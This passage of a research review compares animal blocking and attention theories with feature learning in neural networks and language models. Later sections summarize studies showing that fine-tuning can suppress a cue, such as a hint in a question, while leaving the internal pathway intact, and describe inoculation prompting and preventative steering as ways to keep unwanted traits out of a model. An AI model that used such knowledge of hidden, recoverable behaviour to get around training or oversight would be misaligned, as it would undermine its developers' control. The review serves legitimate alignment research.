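The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain latent inhibition. If X begins with no strength and no outcome occurs, the error is zero and nothing changes. Both attention theories can explain it. In Pearce and Hall's model, the animal correctly expects nothing, so X loses associability. In Mackintosh's theory, attention to X falls because X predicts nothing any better than its surroundings do. Learned irrelevance favors Mackintosh's theory, because the outcomes in its first phase stay surprising, which should keep X's associability high under Pearce and Hall's model.

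Sosa and Treviño also describe more direct signs of the change. Untrained rats rear up or touch a light bulb when it comes on, and they do so less as the light repeats without consequence. Pairing the light with food brings the behavior back. The surroundings matter as well: latent inhibition depends on how well the place in which the animal meets X comes to predict X. Esber and Haselgrove therefore subtract a term for this from the cue's total salience,

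α_X = φ_X + ε_X − k ΣV_pre→X,

where V_pre→X is how strongly a preceding event or the setting predicts X, and k is a constant between 0 and 1.

The animal's needs during exposure also affect later learning. Killcross and Balleine found that rats first exposed to a cue while hungry were later slow to link it with food, and rats first exposed while thirsty were slow to link it with water, regardless of their state during the later training. So the rats had apparently not just stopped noticing the cue. A single associability value for X that applies to every outcome can't describe this result.

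### What could play the part of associability in a network

The Adam optimizer gives every weight its own step size, which at first sight looks like associability. Leaving out small corrections, it changes a weight by

Δw = −η m / √v,

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient and v a running average of the squared gradient. In a linear network with inputs of 1, the size of the gradient equals the size of the prediction error, so √v is roughly the recent error. Pearce and Hall's associability is also the recent error, but theirs multiplies learning and Adam's divides it.

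If a cue has long produced errors of about 0.01 and an unexpected outcome then produces an error of 1, the weight's next step under Adam's usual settings is about 3η. If the cue has instead been followed at random by outcomes of 1 and −1, so that the error was always about 1, the same surprise produces a step of about 0.1η. A history of small errors therefore speeds up the response to a surprise, which is the reverse of latent inhibition. A history of large, random errors slows it down, which looks like learned irrelevance. But a feature that perfectly predicts its outcome and a feature that never mattered can produce the same history of tiny gradients, and Adam then treats them alike because its step sizes depend on that history rather than on the cue's reliability. Fine-tuning also usually starts with new running averages of the gradients, so the history from pretraining is lost.

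The weights themselves are a better candidate. In the two-layer network with a separate path for each cue, a cue's current strength multiplies the effect of the error. Esber and Haselgrove's model leads to nearly the same rule. If the outcome has always followed the cue, V̄ is zero and the cue's acquired salience is proportional to V. If the cue also has little physical salience, its strength changes in proportion to V times the error. Sosa and Treviño's simulations of such cues produce S-shaped learning curves, slow at first and then fast, as do deep linear networks.

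This strengthens blocking. Suppose that X starts at 0.01, A has reached 0.922, and A's growth rate is twice X's. After AX+ training, X ends at 0.0104, compared with 0.095 in a control where A also starts at 0.01. X barely grows in the blocking case because both the error and its own strength are small.

The network differs from Esber and Haselgrove's model when an expected outcome is omitted. The omission makes the cue more salient in their model, but in the network it lowers the cue's strength and slows later learning. The network also has no counterpart to latent inhibition. If X produces no output and the target is zero, there is no gradient, so X is as easy to learn about afterwards as before. Weight decay could weaken X's path in the meantime, but it would do so whether or not X appeared.

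### Rules, exceptions and compressed representations

A hidden layer can also lose a feature by compression, when the network represents inputs that differ in that feature in the same way. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people and networks on a task in which early success encourages this compression.

In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort pictures of eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. A rule based on one feature gave the right answer for six bugs. The other two bugs were exceptions, which people could recognize only by also using the features that the rule ignored. People trained for five blocks of 48 trials with feedback, then took a test without it.

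Three groups saw each bug equally often overall but in different orders. In the simple-to-complex group, the share of exceptions rose from none in the first block to half in the last. The complex-to-simple group had the same blocks in reverse. In the group with no curriculum, a quarter of the trials in every block were exceptions.

For each person, the researchers trained a network on the same trials in the same order. Each network had three inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and very small starting weights, and it took one gradient step after each trial. The researchers then worked out which strategy best explained each person's and each network's test answers.

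| Order of training | People using rule and exceptions | People using rule only | Networks using rule and exceptions | Networks using rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

The remaining people and networks answered at random, gave the same answer throughout, or followed some other simple rule. Without a curriculum, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block, below chance, because they applied the rule to those too. All 63 networks in that condition went through a similar phase. The networks match people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate and the amount of hidden-layer noise to reproduce people's average accuracy.

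The people who began with only the rule did best, whereas they should have done worst if learning the rule simply blocked the other features. The likely reason is that an exception contradicts the rule, so a learner who applies the rule to it makes a large error, much as Kamin's rats did when the shock suddenly became stronger. Blocking requires the earlier cue to predict the outcome correctly, and the rule did not do this for exceptions. The experiment instead tests whether learners can learn from a large error when they have stopped using the features needed to correct it.

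Part of the difference between the groups came from what the networks had seen last. The researchers retrained all the networks on the same additional block, in which a quarter of the trials were exceptions. The disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so those networks had mostly forgotten the exceptions. The advantage of the simple-to-complex order on the exceptions only shrank, from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

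Rubruck and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning exceptions to weak gradients. Once a network has discarded a dimension, that dimension produces almost no activity, so gradient descent changes its weights very little. In the two-layer equations, this could happen because the gradient for each of a cue's two weights is proportional to the other weight. If both weights are near zero, both gradients are small even when the error is large. With a constant error, a cue that starts at a strength of 0.0001 takes three times as long to reach 0.1 as one that starts at 0.01.

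The study reports hidden-layer activity, not gradients, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. Its measure, the participation ratio, is 1 if the eight bugs lie along a single line in the hidden layer and rises as they spread over more dimensions. The ratio was slightly higher after the simple-to-complex order than without a curriculum (2.37 against 2.27), and networks with a higher ratio classified the exceptions more accurately (r = 0.70). That correlation might only mean that a network has to separate the exceptions to learn them.

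A second experiment manipulated prior learning directly. Before the main task, 1,027 new people and their matched networks learned to sort other bugs. Half could use a single feature, and the rest had to combine two. The single-feature task left the networks' representations nearly one-dimensional, with a participation ratio of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after the two-feature task. In the main task without a curriculum, the networks from the single-feature task were worse at the exceptions towards the end of training, but only by 3 percentage points. The simple-to-complex order improved their test performance on the exceptions by 5.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the other networks.

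People showed the same pattern. The curriculum raised the share who had mastered both the rule and the exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% after single-feature training, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after two-feature training. The researchers also estimated attention from reaction times, assuming that people slow down when a feature they are attending to changes. Those who had narrowed their attention most during single-feature training gained most from the curriculum.

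To test whether the hidden layer was responsible, Rubruck and colleagues froze it at its starting values and trained only the output weights. The benefit of the curriculum then no longer depended on the earlier task (11.1 and 11.3 points). This is good evidence that earlier learning acts through the representation, but it isn't conclusive, because the frozen networks also needed much larger starting weights to work at all.

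### Which feature comes first

If a network represents the feature it learned first more strongly, training the neglected feature first might be a simple way to correct this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tried this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained four-layer networks to report two features of 32-bit strings through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, while the network was learning the hard feature.

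Training the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Some of the remaining gap was due to the measurement. A network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, and the first measure missed those steps. A measure that counted every pattern of the four relevant bits showed no gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but still showed a large one in networks that had learned both features together.

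These experiments concern learning order rather than blocking. Each feature had its own target, and therefore its own error, and the easy feature did not help predict the hard feature's target.

A follow-up experiment did make the features compete. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the last hidden layer of trained networks to predict a label that both features indicated equally well. When the features were reliable, the classifiers relied strongly on the easy one. Both features had been available and fully learned, and the new classifiers started with no prediction, so earlier learning had not reduced the prediction error. The easy feature's stronger representation was enough to produce the preference, which makes it the nearest equivalent in these experiments to a cue with high acquired salience.

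The choice of optimizer made little difference to the gap between the features, except in combination with dropout, which switches off random units during training. With moderate dropout, networks trained with Adam or some similar optimizers ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature, but only at the end of long training. Earlier, the easy feature still dominated, even though the networks already handled the hard one well.

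### Early deprivation

Early experience has a more drastic effect on vision. A kitten that has one eye covered during a window early in life, called a critical period, permanently loses vision in that eye, while covering both eyes does less harm. Biologists usually attribute the end of this period to chemical changes that make the brain less adaptable. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the effect in networks whose capacity to change stays constant.

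Their networks had two parallel pathways that received the same input and added their outputs. The researchers stopped one pathway from learning for 150 passes through the data. When they did this at the start of training, the other pathway learned everything, and the paused pathway learned almost nothing even after they let it learn again. A pause in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late pause had no noticeable effect. A short early pause had a larger effect in deeper networks.

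This is blocking between two pathways in the network that share an error. By the time the deprived pathway could learn, the open one already produced the right output. Another simulation supports this reading. The researchers permanently removed one feature from the open pathway, following an experiment in which the biologist Ray Guillery damaged a small area of a kitten's open eye. The deprived pathway then learned only that feature, so it could still learn where an error remained.

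The complete network gave the same answers in every case, so testing only its output would not have revealed the deprivation.

Kleinman and colleagues also found cases in which earlier training harmed the final result. Their networks had to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers from a sample of its entries, which is possible if a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. Networks that first trained for long enough on a table with ten patterns were worse at a later table with five. Training first on a table with two patterns did no harm, and a network with a single layer was unaffected. The damage appeared with 2,000 known entries and disappeared with 3,000 or more. With few entries, many different tables fit the data, and the starting weights influence which one the network finds, just as they influence which solution a linear network finds in blocking.

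### What pretraining makes easy

Features that pretraining has made easy for a language model to extract have an advantage in fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by fine-tuning models, including BERT and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A target feature, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, always gave the right answer. A misleading feature, such as a particular opening word, usually accompanied it. The researchers varied the share of training sentences in which the misleading feature appeared without the target, from none to half.

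To measure extractability, they trained a separate classifier to detect each feature and recorded how quickly it became accurate. Across 20 datasets, the easier the target was to extract relative to the misleading feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to adopt the target.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* later repeated the test with rewards instead of labels. GPT-2 continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the target feature was present and for negative text if it was absent. With the most extractable targets, the model needed no counterexamples to stop following the misleading feature. With three harder targets, it needed them in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. The pattern was less clear on prompts that contained only the target, which never appeared in training. It also describes only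 successful training, because the researchers discarded runs in which the model failed to learn the basic task.

Both studies compare features that pretraining had left more or less extractable, but neither changes the pretraining itself. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to varying a model's history by testing RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after different amounts of pretraining. As in an overshadowing experiment, the fine-tuning data fitted a grammatical feature and a superficial one equally well. A control first established that the model could learn each feature on its own. The models learned to represent grammatical features early but came to rely on them over superficial ones only after far more pretraining, so being able to extract a feature is not enough to make a model rely on it.

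In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed when pretraining helps a feature, using two-layer linear networks with a separate path for each feature. After pretraining, they kept the first layer's learned weights, reset the second layer, and set the network's output to zero. Fine-tuning therefore began with the full error, so no feature could block another by already predicting the target.

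If many solutions fit the fine-tuning data, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest value of a certain penalty. The penalty depends on the scale of the weights before pretraining and after the reset. When the weights start small and the first layer's are larger than the second's, it approaches

Σ β_i² / |p_i|,

where β_i is the strength of feature i after fine-tuning and p_i its strength after pretraining. Features that were strong in pretraining are cheap to use. For AX+ training, in which the two strengths must add up to 1, the smallest penalty gives

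β_A = p_A / (p_A + p_X),

taking both p's as positive. If pretraining left A at 0.9 and X at 0.1, fine-tuning also ends with 0.9 and 0.1. In a linear network with one layer, equally strong inputs and weights starting at zero, each would get half. The past suppresses X here entirely through something like associability.

With large starting weights, or a large reset of the second layer, the penalty approaches Σ β_i², so A and X share the weight equally and pretraining makes no difference. When the second layer starts out much larger than the first and the reset is small, the penalty approaches Σ |β_i|, which favors using few features, regardless of pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't combine the strongest bias toward few features with the strongest dependence on pretraining, though it can have some of each.

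They also tested how the starting weights affect a deeper image network, which they pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others. Larger starting weights throughout the network worsened results after fine-tuning, and smaller ones in the early layers improved them, as the theory suggests. They did not control which features the old and new classes shared, so the prediction about two competing features remains untested in this network.

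Pretraining and latent inhibition seem to affect later learning in opposite ways. Mere exposure to a cue makes an animal slower to learn about it, whereas pretraining usually makes a network learn faster. One reason is that pretraining strengthens the features that help to predict the next word, rather than merely exposing the network to them. A language model's history therefore resembles that of people in a learned predictiveness experiment more than that of a rat shown a light that predicts nothing.

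Features that did not help are a closer match to learned irrelevance. *What shapes feature representations?* suggests that pretraining may suppress features that a later task needs, which could be why it helps some tasks more than others. In many cases a classifier could still partly recover the suppressed features. To test for an effect like the one in animals, a researcher could pretrain two copies of a model on the same text, adding a meaningless tag at random places for only one of them, and then fine-tune both on data in which the tag predicts the target. Latent inhibition would make the copy that had seen the tag slower to use it. But that copy might well be faster, because it would already have learned to recognize the tag.

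## Not learned, or learned and not shown

The theories discussed so far treat a weak response to X as a sign of weak learning. That inference needs two premises:

1. Blocked animals respond less to X than control animals do.
2. Animals that respond less to X have learned less about it.

An experiment can establish the first premise directly, but the second is harder to check because the animal's response is usually the only evidence of what it has learned.

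Likewise, when a fine-tuned model's answers don't depend on a feature, the model may have learned nothing about that feature, or it may have learned about it but still answered based on another. In the second case, what it learned could reappear in its answers after a small change to the prompt or the weights.

### The comparator hypothesis

Miller and Matzel rejected the second premise in 1988. According to their comparator hypothesis, an animal associates any events that occur close together, at a rate that depends on their salience, and cues compete at the test, not during learning. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, describe three associations that form during blocking: between X and the outcome, between X and A, and between A and the outcome.

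When X appears alone at the test, it activates the animal's memory of the outcome both directly and indirectly. The direct activation depends on the association between X and the outcome. The indirect activation occurs because X reminds the animal of A, which predicts the outcome. Its strength is the product of the X–A and A–outcome association strengths. The more the direct activation exceeds the indirect activation, the more strongly the animal responds to X.

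Suppose the response equals the difference between the two, and the compound trials raise all three associations to 0.6. Earlier training on A raises its association with the outcome to 0.9, and extinction (presenting A repeatedly without the outcome) lowers it to 0.1.

| Training | Direct | Indirect | Response to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X+ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AX+ | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.24 |
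| A+, then AX+ | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.06 |
| A+, then AX+, then extinction of A | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.54 |

The second and third rows reproduce overshadowing and blocking, although every group has learned equally well that X predicts the outcome. The last row shows the hypothesis's most distinctive prediction, that extinguishing A should restore the response to X without further training on X. Under the original Rescorla-Wagner rule, extinguishing A should not change the response to X, because X is absent from those trials.

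### Recovery after extinction

Denniston and colleagues tested this prediction in 48 rats. Half received eight shocks after AX and eight after another compound, BY. The other half received the same training with X alone in place of AX. The researchers then presented either A or B 216 times without shock. To measure fear of X, they timed how long a thirsty rat took to accumulate five seconds of drinking while X was on.

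When the researchers extinguished B, rats trained on AX feared X less than the control rats did. When they extinguished A instead, the rats feared X more, although they had received no further shocks. Only extinguishing A, the cue that had accompanied X, had this effect, so the recovery was not a general result of spending time in the box or encountering cues without shocks.

A second experiment tested whether the overshadowed cue, X, could make rats fear another cue paired with it. A new sound, Z, came just before X four times, without shock. Rats then feared Z only slightly if A still predicted shock, but strongly if the researchers had already extinguished A. The recovered association could therefore support new learning as well as a response.

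Other laboratories have often failed to find recovery. Denniston and colleagues report that Holland extinguished the competing cue, A, in seven experiments, and the response to X weakened each time. They suggest that his rats' weak response to X came from generalization decrement, in which case extinguishing A would also remove some of the fear that had generalized from AX to X. Rauhut and colleagues found no recovery either, even when they trained A to signal the absence of shock. Their competing cue was a two-minute silence, made by switching off a noise and a fan. Denniston and colleagues suspect that such a cue is hard to extinguish, but say they do not know which detail of the procedure matters.

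They also list 14 studies that found recovery from cue competition or a related effect, in rats and in people. Miller is an author of eight, but the other six make it unlikely that recovery is specific to one laboratory. No theory yet predicts when recovery will occur.

### Learning about a cue that is absent

The animal might learn about X during the extinction of A, so recovery does not show that it knew about X all along. Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed this explanation in 1994 by changing one assumption of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. In their version, when a cue is absent but its usual companion is present, the absent cue has negative salience, so its strength moves in the opposite direction to its companion's.

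In the earlier example, AX+ training left A at 0.667 and X at 0.333. A's salience is again set to 0.4, and X's is set to −0.1 when X is absent. Extinguishing A removes 0.667 from its strength and adds a quarter of that amount to X. X rises to 0.5, so the animal now expects the outcome more strongly when X appears than it did at the end of compound training. Dickinson and Burke reached a similar prediction by revising another theory. In their account, A reminds the animal of both X and the outcome, and recalling them together strengthens the link between them.

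Denniston and colleagues added a third cue, Y, to distinguish these theories from the comparator hypothesis. Rats received AX and then XY, each followed by a harmless buzzer. The researchers then extinguished A, paired the buzzer with shock, and tested Y. A and Y had never appeared together, so Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule doesn't predict any change in Y. But these rats feared Y less than rats that had spent the extinction phase in the box without A.

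Denniston and colleagues conclude that extinguishing A released X, which then suppressed the response to Y. But they had to extend the hypothesis to reach this conclusion. The original version implied that a blocked cue could still block another, but Williams had shown in 1996 that it did not. In the extended version, the comparison cue has comparison cues of its own. The experiment also lacked a control in which the researchers extinguished an unrelated cue, although their earlier experiments make it unlikely that the loss of fear had spread from A to Y.

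### Backward blocking and belief

In backward blocking, A+ training after AX+ training reduces the response to X. The comparator hypothesis predicts this because the further training strengthens A's association with the outcome. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule also predicts it. In the same example, further A+ training raises A's associative strength from 0.667 to 1 and lowers X's from 0.333 to 0.25.

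Another explanation treats the learner as weighing possible causes. Suppose that someone falls ill after eating two foods. Learning that one of them causes illness by itself leaves less reason to suspect the other. Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning*, mention a Bayesian version of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, called the Kalman filter, that can account for backward blocking in this way. It keeps track of how uncertain each strength is and how the uncertainties are related. When A appears alone, the estimate for X changes by

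ΔV_X = [C_AX / (C_AA + σ²)] × (λ − V_A),

where C_AA is the variance of the estimate for A, C_AX is the covariance between the estimates for A and X, and σ² is the amount of random variation in the outcome.

AX+ trials determine that the two strengths add up to 1 but not how to divide it, so if one is higher, the other must be lower, and the covariance becomes negative. If both estimates start at 0 with a variance of 1 and no covariance, many AX+ trials bring each to 0.5, with a variance of 0.5 and a covariance of −0.5. With σ² at 0.1, one A+ trial then lowers X from 0.5 to 0.08, while one trial of A without the outcome would instead raise it to 0.92. Van Hamme and Wasserman assumed a negative salience for the absent cue, whereas here the negative sign follows from the uncertainty about how the total is divided.

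If this learner assumes that the true strengths never change, the order of the trials does not affect its final estimates. Forward and backward blocking should then be equally strong, but in people they are not.

Vogel, Glynn and Wagner (2015), in *Cue competition effects in human causal learning*, asked 32 students to work out which foods caused an imaginary patient's allergic reactions. The table shows how many points, on a 100-point scale, training on A alone moved their ratings of X in the expected direction.

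| Training on A alone | Before AX+ | After AX+ |
|---|---|---|
| A causes a reaction (blocking) | 22.1 | −0.2 |
| A causes no reaction (the reverse of blocking) | 19.0 | 25.6 |

Students showed forward blocking but no backward blocking, even though later information that food A was harmless strongly raised their ratings of food X. Logic can explain part of this pattern. If A and X together cause a reaction and A alone does not, X is probably responsible. If A alone does cause one, X might be harmless or might cause the same reaction. The Kalman filter doesn't capture this difference because it adds the effects of the foods together. But logic doesn't explain why blocking depended on the order in which students received the information.

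Vogel and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people replay remembered AX trials when they later see A alone. After seeing that A was harmless, students overestimated how often they had seen AX, which suggests that A reminded them of the compound. A distracting memory task also weakened the effect of this information when it came after the AX trials, but not measurably when it came before them.

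Nazlı and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In each experiment, 50 volunteers saw one or two everyday objects followed by another object, and had to decide quickly whether the last object was electronic. Nobody told them that the earlier objects predicted the last one. The test measured how much faster they responded when the last object was the one that usually followed the earlier objects than when it was unexpected.

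In the forward experiment, this advantage was 19 milliseconds for the cue that should have been blocked and 8 for its control, so people learned more about the cue that should have been blocked. In the backward experiment, it was 0 milliseconds for the blocked cue and 10 for the control. Nazlı and colleagues suggest that the new cue drew attention in the forward design because people already knew the old one. In the first phase of the backward design, both cues are equally new, so neither would draw more attention for being new.

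These differences are small, and the researchers excluded about 40% of participants for failing simple accuracy checks. Still, the result adds to Schmidt and De Houwer's finding that people who learned without trying showed no forward blocking or overshadowing. It suggests that later experience can weaken what people learned about an absent cue, even if they were not deliberately reasoning about causes.

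In rats, the evidence for backward blocking depends on what the cue already predicts. Denniston and colleagues report that Miller and Matute found no backward blocking once X predicted shock, but did find it when A and X had predicted only a neutral event that they later paired with shock.

### What gradient descent predicts

Plain gradient descent, like the original Rescorla-Wagner rule, leaves X's weight unchanged when X's input is 0. A linear network with separate inputs therefore shows neither recovery nor backward blocking.

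Shared weights change this. Suppose that A and X are equally strong inputs with an overlap of c, meaning that training on A alone changes X by a fraction c of the change in A:

ΔV_X = c ΔV_A.

This holds in a linear network trained with any loss. If AX+ training has brought both cues to 0.5, extinguishing A lowers A from 0.5 to 0.

| Overlap between A and X | X before | X after extinction of A |
|---|---|---|
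| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Positive overlap gives the result Holland found in rats, and only negative overlap gives recovery. Coding an absent feature as −1 instead of 0 can also produce recovery, because it reverses the sign of the gradient, much as Van Hamme and Wasserman's negative salience does. A bias has the opposite effect, because extinguishing A lowers the bias and therefore the response to X.

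If a fine-tuned model starts using X after a researcher extinguishes A, the extinction training may have changed the model's response to X. The result does not by itself show that the model already had a fully learned but hidden response. The researcher can check this by saving a copy of the model before the extinction training.

Replay can also make gradient descent revise the weight on X. If a researcher mixes the old AX+ examples with new examples in which A appears without the outcome, a linear network trained on squared error ends with a weight of 0 on A and 1 on X. With A+ examples instead, the weight shifts from X to A, as in the mixed training described earlier. These results resemble the Bayesian learner's, but the network reaches them only by training on the old examples again.

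### Looking for the neglected feature inside a network

Researchers can look for a neglected feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the feature from a network's internal activity while the network's weights stay fixed. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen used probes on networks trained with images in which an object's shape, color and texture could vary independently. When shape and color both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could detect color almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape much less accurately. In some layers, it detected shape less accurately than from an untrained network.

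Probes detected all three features well above chance even in the untrained network, color best and texture worst, so detecting a feature after training does not show that the network learned anything about it during training. Trained networks also favored the features that were easiest to detect before training.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They took an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned it to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In one version of the training data, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group of test images.

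| Training images | Test images with mixed backgrounds | Test birds on plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Background matches in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Birds on plain gray | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The gray images are close to an X? test. The network trained on perfectly matched backgrounds did almost as well on them as the one trained without backgrounds, so by this measure the background had hardly overshadowed the bird. The network trained on matched backgrounds failed on mixed ones because the background influenced its answers more than the bird did. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that its logits were close to the sum of the logits for the bird and the background shown separately, so the comparison with a summed prediction is more plausible here than for deep networks in general.

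High accuracy doesn't rule out a difference in strength, since a weak response to the bird can be enough to choose the right label. Pretraining may also have supplied many of the bird features. Removing a feature can itself bias the prediction. In other tests by the same researchers, a blank space could make a network more likely to predict the digit 1, which has fewer white pixels than 0.

To fix this, they discarded the network's last layer and trained a new one on a small set in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. On the standard bird dataset, where 95% of backgrounds match the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, though average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The same method raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% at judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a task where words such as "never" were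 a misleading sign of contradiction.

Networks trained from scratch gave a more mixed result. Each image had an easy digit in its top half and a harder picture below, and both predicted the label. When the two always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and classified the worst group of mismatched images with 0% accuracy. A new classifier could still recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the easy digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the training images, the new classifier recovered the harder feature well in every case.

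Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks can suppress a useful feature, as Hermann and Lampinen found, but argue that this is uncommon in practical tasks. However, *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. A classifier trained on selected features from all layers performed significantly better on the worst group in several standard tests. So if last-layer retraining fails, the feature may still be available in an earlier layer.

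### Suppression without deletion

Researchers can trace how a feature becomes hidden in a simple enough network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstruct them. Each number represented one feature, so several features had to share the same internal directions. The researchers gave two features, A and B, opposite directions. They then penalized any output for B while still training the network to reconstruct the other features.

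At first, they froze the weights that produced the internal representation. B's output fell almost to zero and no longer distinguished inputs with B from those without it. They measured this by the probability that an input with B produces a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring a single bias to its earlier value raised this probability from 0.505 to 0.815, because the final ReLU had been cutting off a signal that still contained information about B. The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms, the network detected 35.5% of the inputs with B.

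When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, B's output grew but responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, so a larger output would not have been enough to demonstrate recovery.

The bias no longer restored B when the internal representation could also change. The weights that carried B into the network shrank to about a hundredth of their original size, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A nonlinear probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. A small amount of noise reduced that score to chance, so the remaining trace of B was fragile.

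Training only on the other 15 outputs also weakened B, because B interfered with them. With B's input set to zero during this training, its input weights had zero gradient and did not change. The linear probe's score still fell to 0.702 because the rest of the representation had changed. Training on other features can therefore make a feature harder for a probe to read without changing that feature's input weights.

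These experiments penalized cue B directly instead of making it compete with another cue, and the networks were tiny. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied suppression in two language models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Their cue was a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four ways of training a model to answer as it would without the hint.

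All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less, but correct hints lost about as much influence. In training, every hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong hints by less than a tenth. A test that used only wrong hints placed before the question would have missed both problems.

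Gupta and colleagues also examined a few attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in the text. Earlier work had shown that these heads carry information from hints to the answer. Setting their activity to what it was on the same question without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused after training, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had therefore left this pathway in place. This evidence comes from the remaining errors, so it does not show that the pathway was still active on questions where the hint no longer caused an error.

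### What each measurement can establish

| Measurement | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior with X alone | The model can use X to choose the answer | X may be too weak to change the answer, or another part of the model may hide it |
| Linear probe for X | The model's activity contains information about X in a simple form | The information may be in another layer or a more complicated form |
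| Retraining the last layer | The existing features are enough to solve the task without A | Earlier layers may contain features that the last layer lacks |

A network can represent a feature without relying on it, so a successful probe does not show that the model has learned to associate X with the outcome. Retraining the last layer has the same limitation, because the new layer learns the association from new examples. The gray-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues is better evidence of an association because it used the network's original last layer.

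A researcher also has to apply these measurements to the control model to tell whether blocking prevented learning. If a probe detects X equally well in both models but only the control responds to X alone, the blocked model has kept its representation of X. It may have failed to connect X to the outcome, or the connection may exist but be suppressed. Resetting individual parts of the network, as Samanta and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues did, can help distinguish these possibilities without further training.

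Researchers who studied blocking in animals largely lacked such measurements and relied on indirect tests, such as extinguishing A and testing X again.

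## Blocking on purpose: supplying the unwanted explanation during fine-tuning

Blocking is a problem for a researcher who wants a model to learn every useful feature of its training data, but a developer could try to cause it deliberately to keep a model from learning something. Suppose a set of training answers is useful but in Spanish, and the developer wants the model to keep answering in English. Spanish is then an unwanted trait, where a trait is any recognizable property of a model's output. If the developer adds something to the training that already makes the model write Spanish, the Spanish answers produce less error, so there is less pressure to change how the model answers ordinary requests. The developer removes the addition before releasing the model.

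In conditioning notation, the ordinary request is X, the addition is A, and the Spanish in the training answers is the outcome. Training pairs A and X together with the outcome (AX+), and the released model receives X alone. The table lists four methods with this structure.

| Method | What is added (A) | Why it already produces the trait | Fixed during AX+ training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual fitting | A classifier that uses only a misleading feature | Separate training on that feature | Yes |
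| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that asks for the trait | The model can follow instructions | No, the model can learn more about it |
| Preventative steering | A constant push to the model's internal activity | Researchers choose a push that produces the trait | Yes |
| Inoculation adapters | A small set of extra weights | Fine-tuning on the trait alone | Yes |

Researchers at Anthropic explain inoculation prompting as a way to "remove optimization pressure", which is close to the idea of a shared prediction error. This similarity doesn't prove that these methods work as blocking does, but the comparison leads to testable predictions. The addition, A, should work only if it already produces the unwanted trait, and it should also suppress learning of any wanted trait it produces. An addition that makes the trait less likely should instead strengthen learning of it, as in superconditioning.

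### Fitting what a biased model gets wrong

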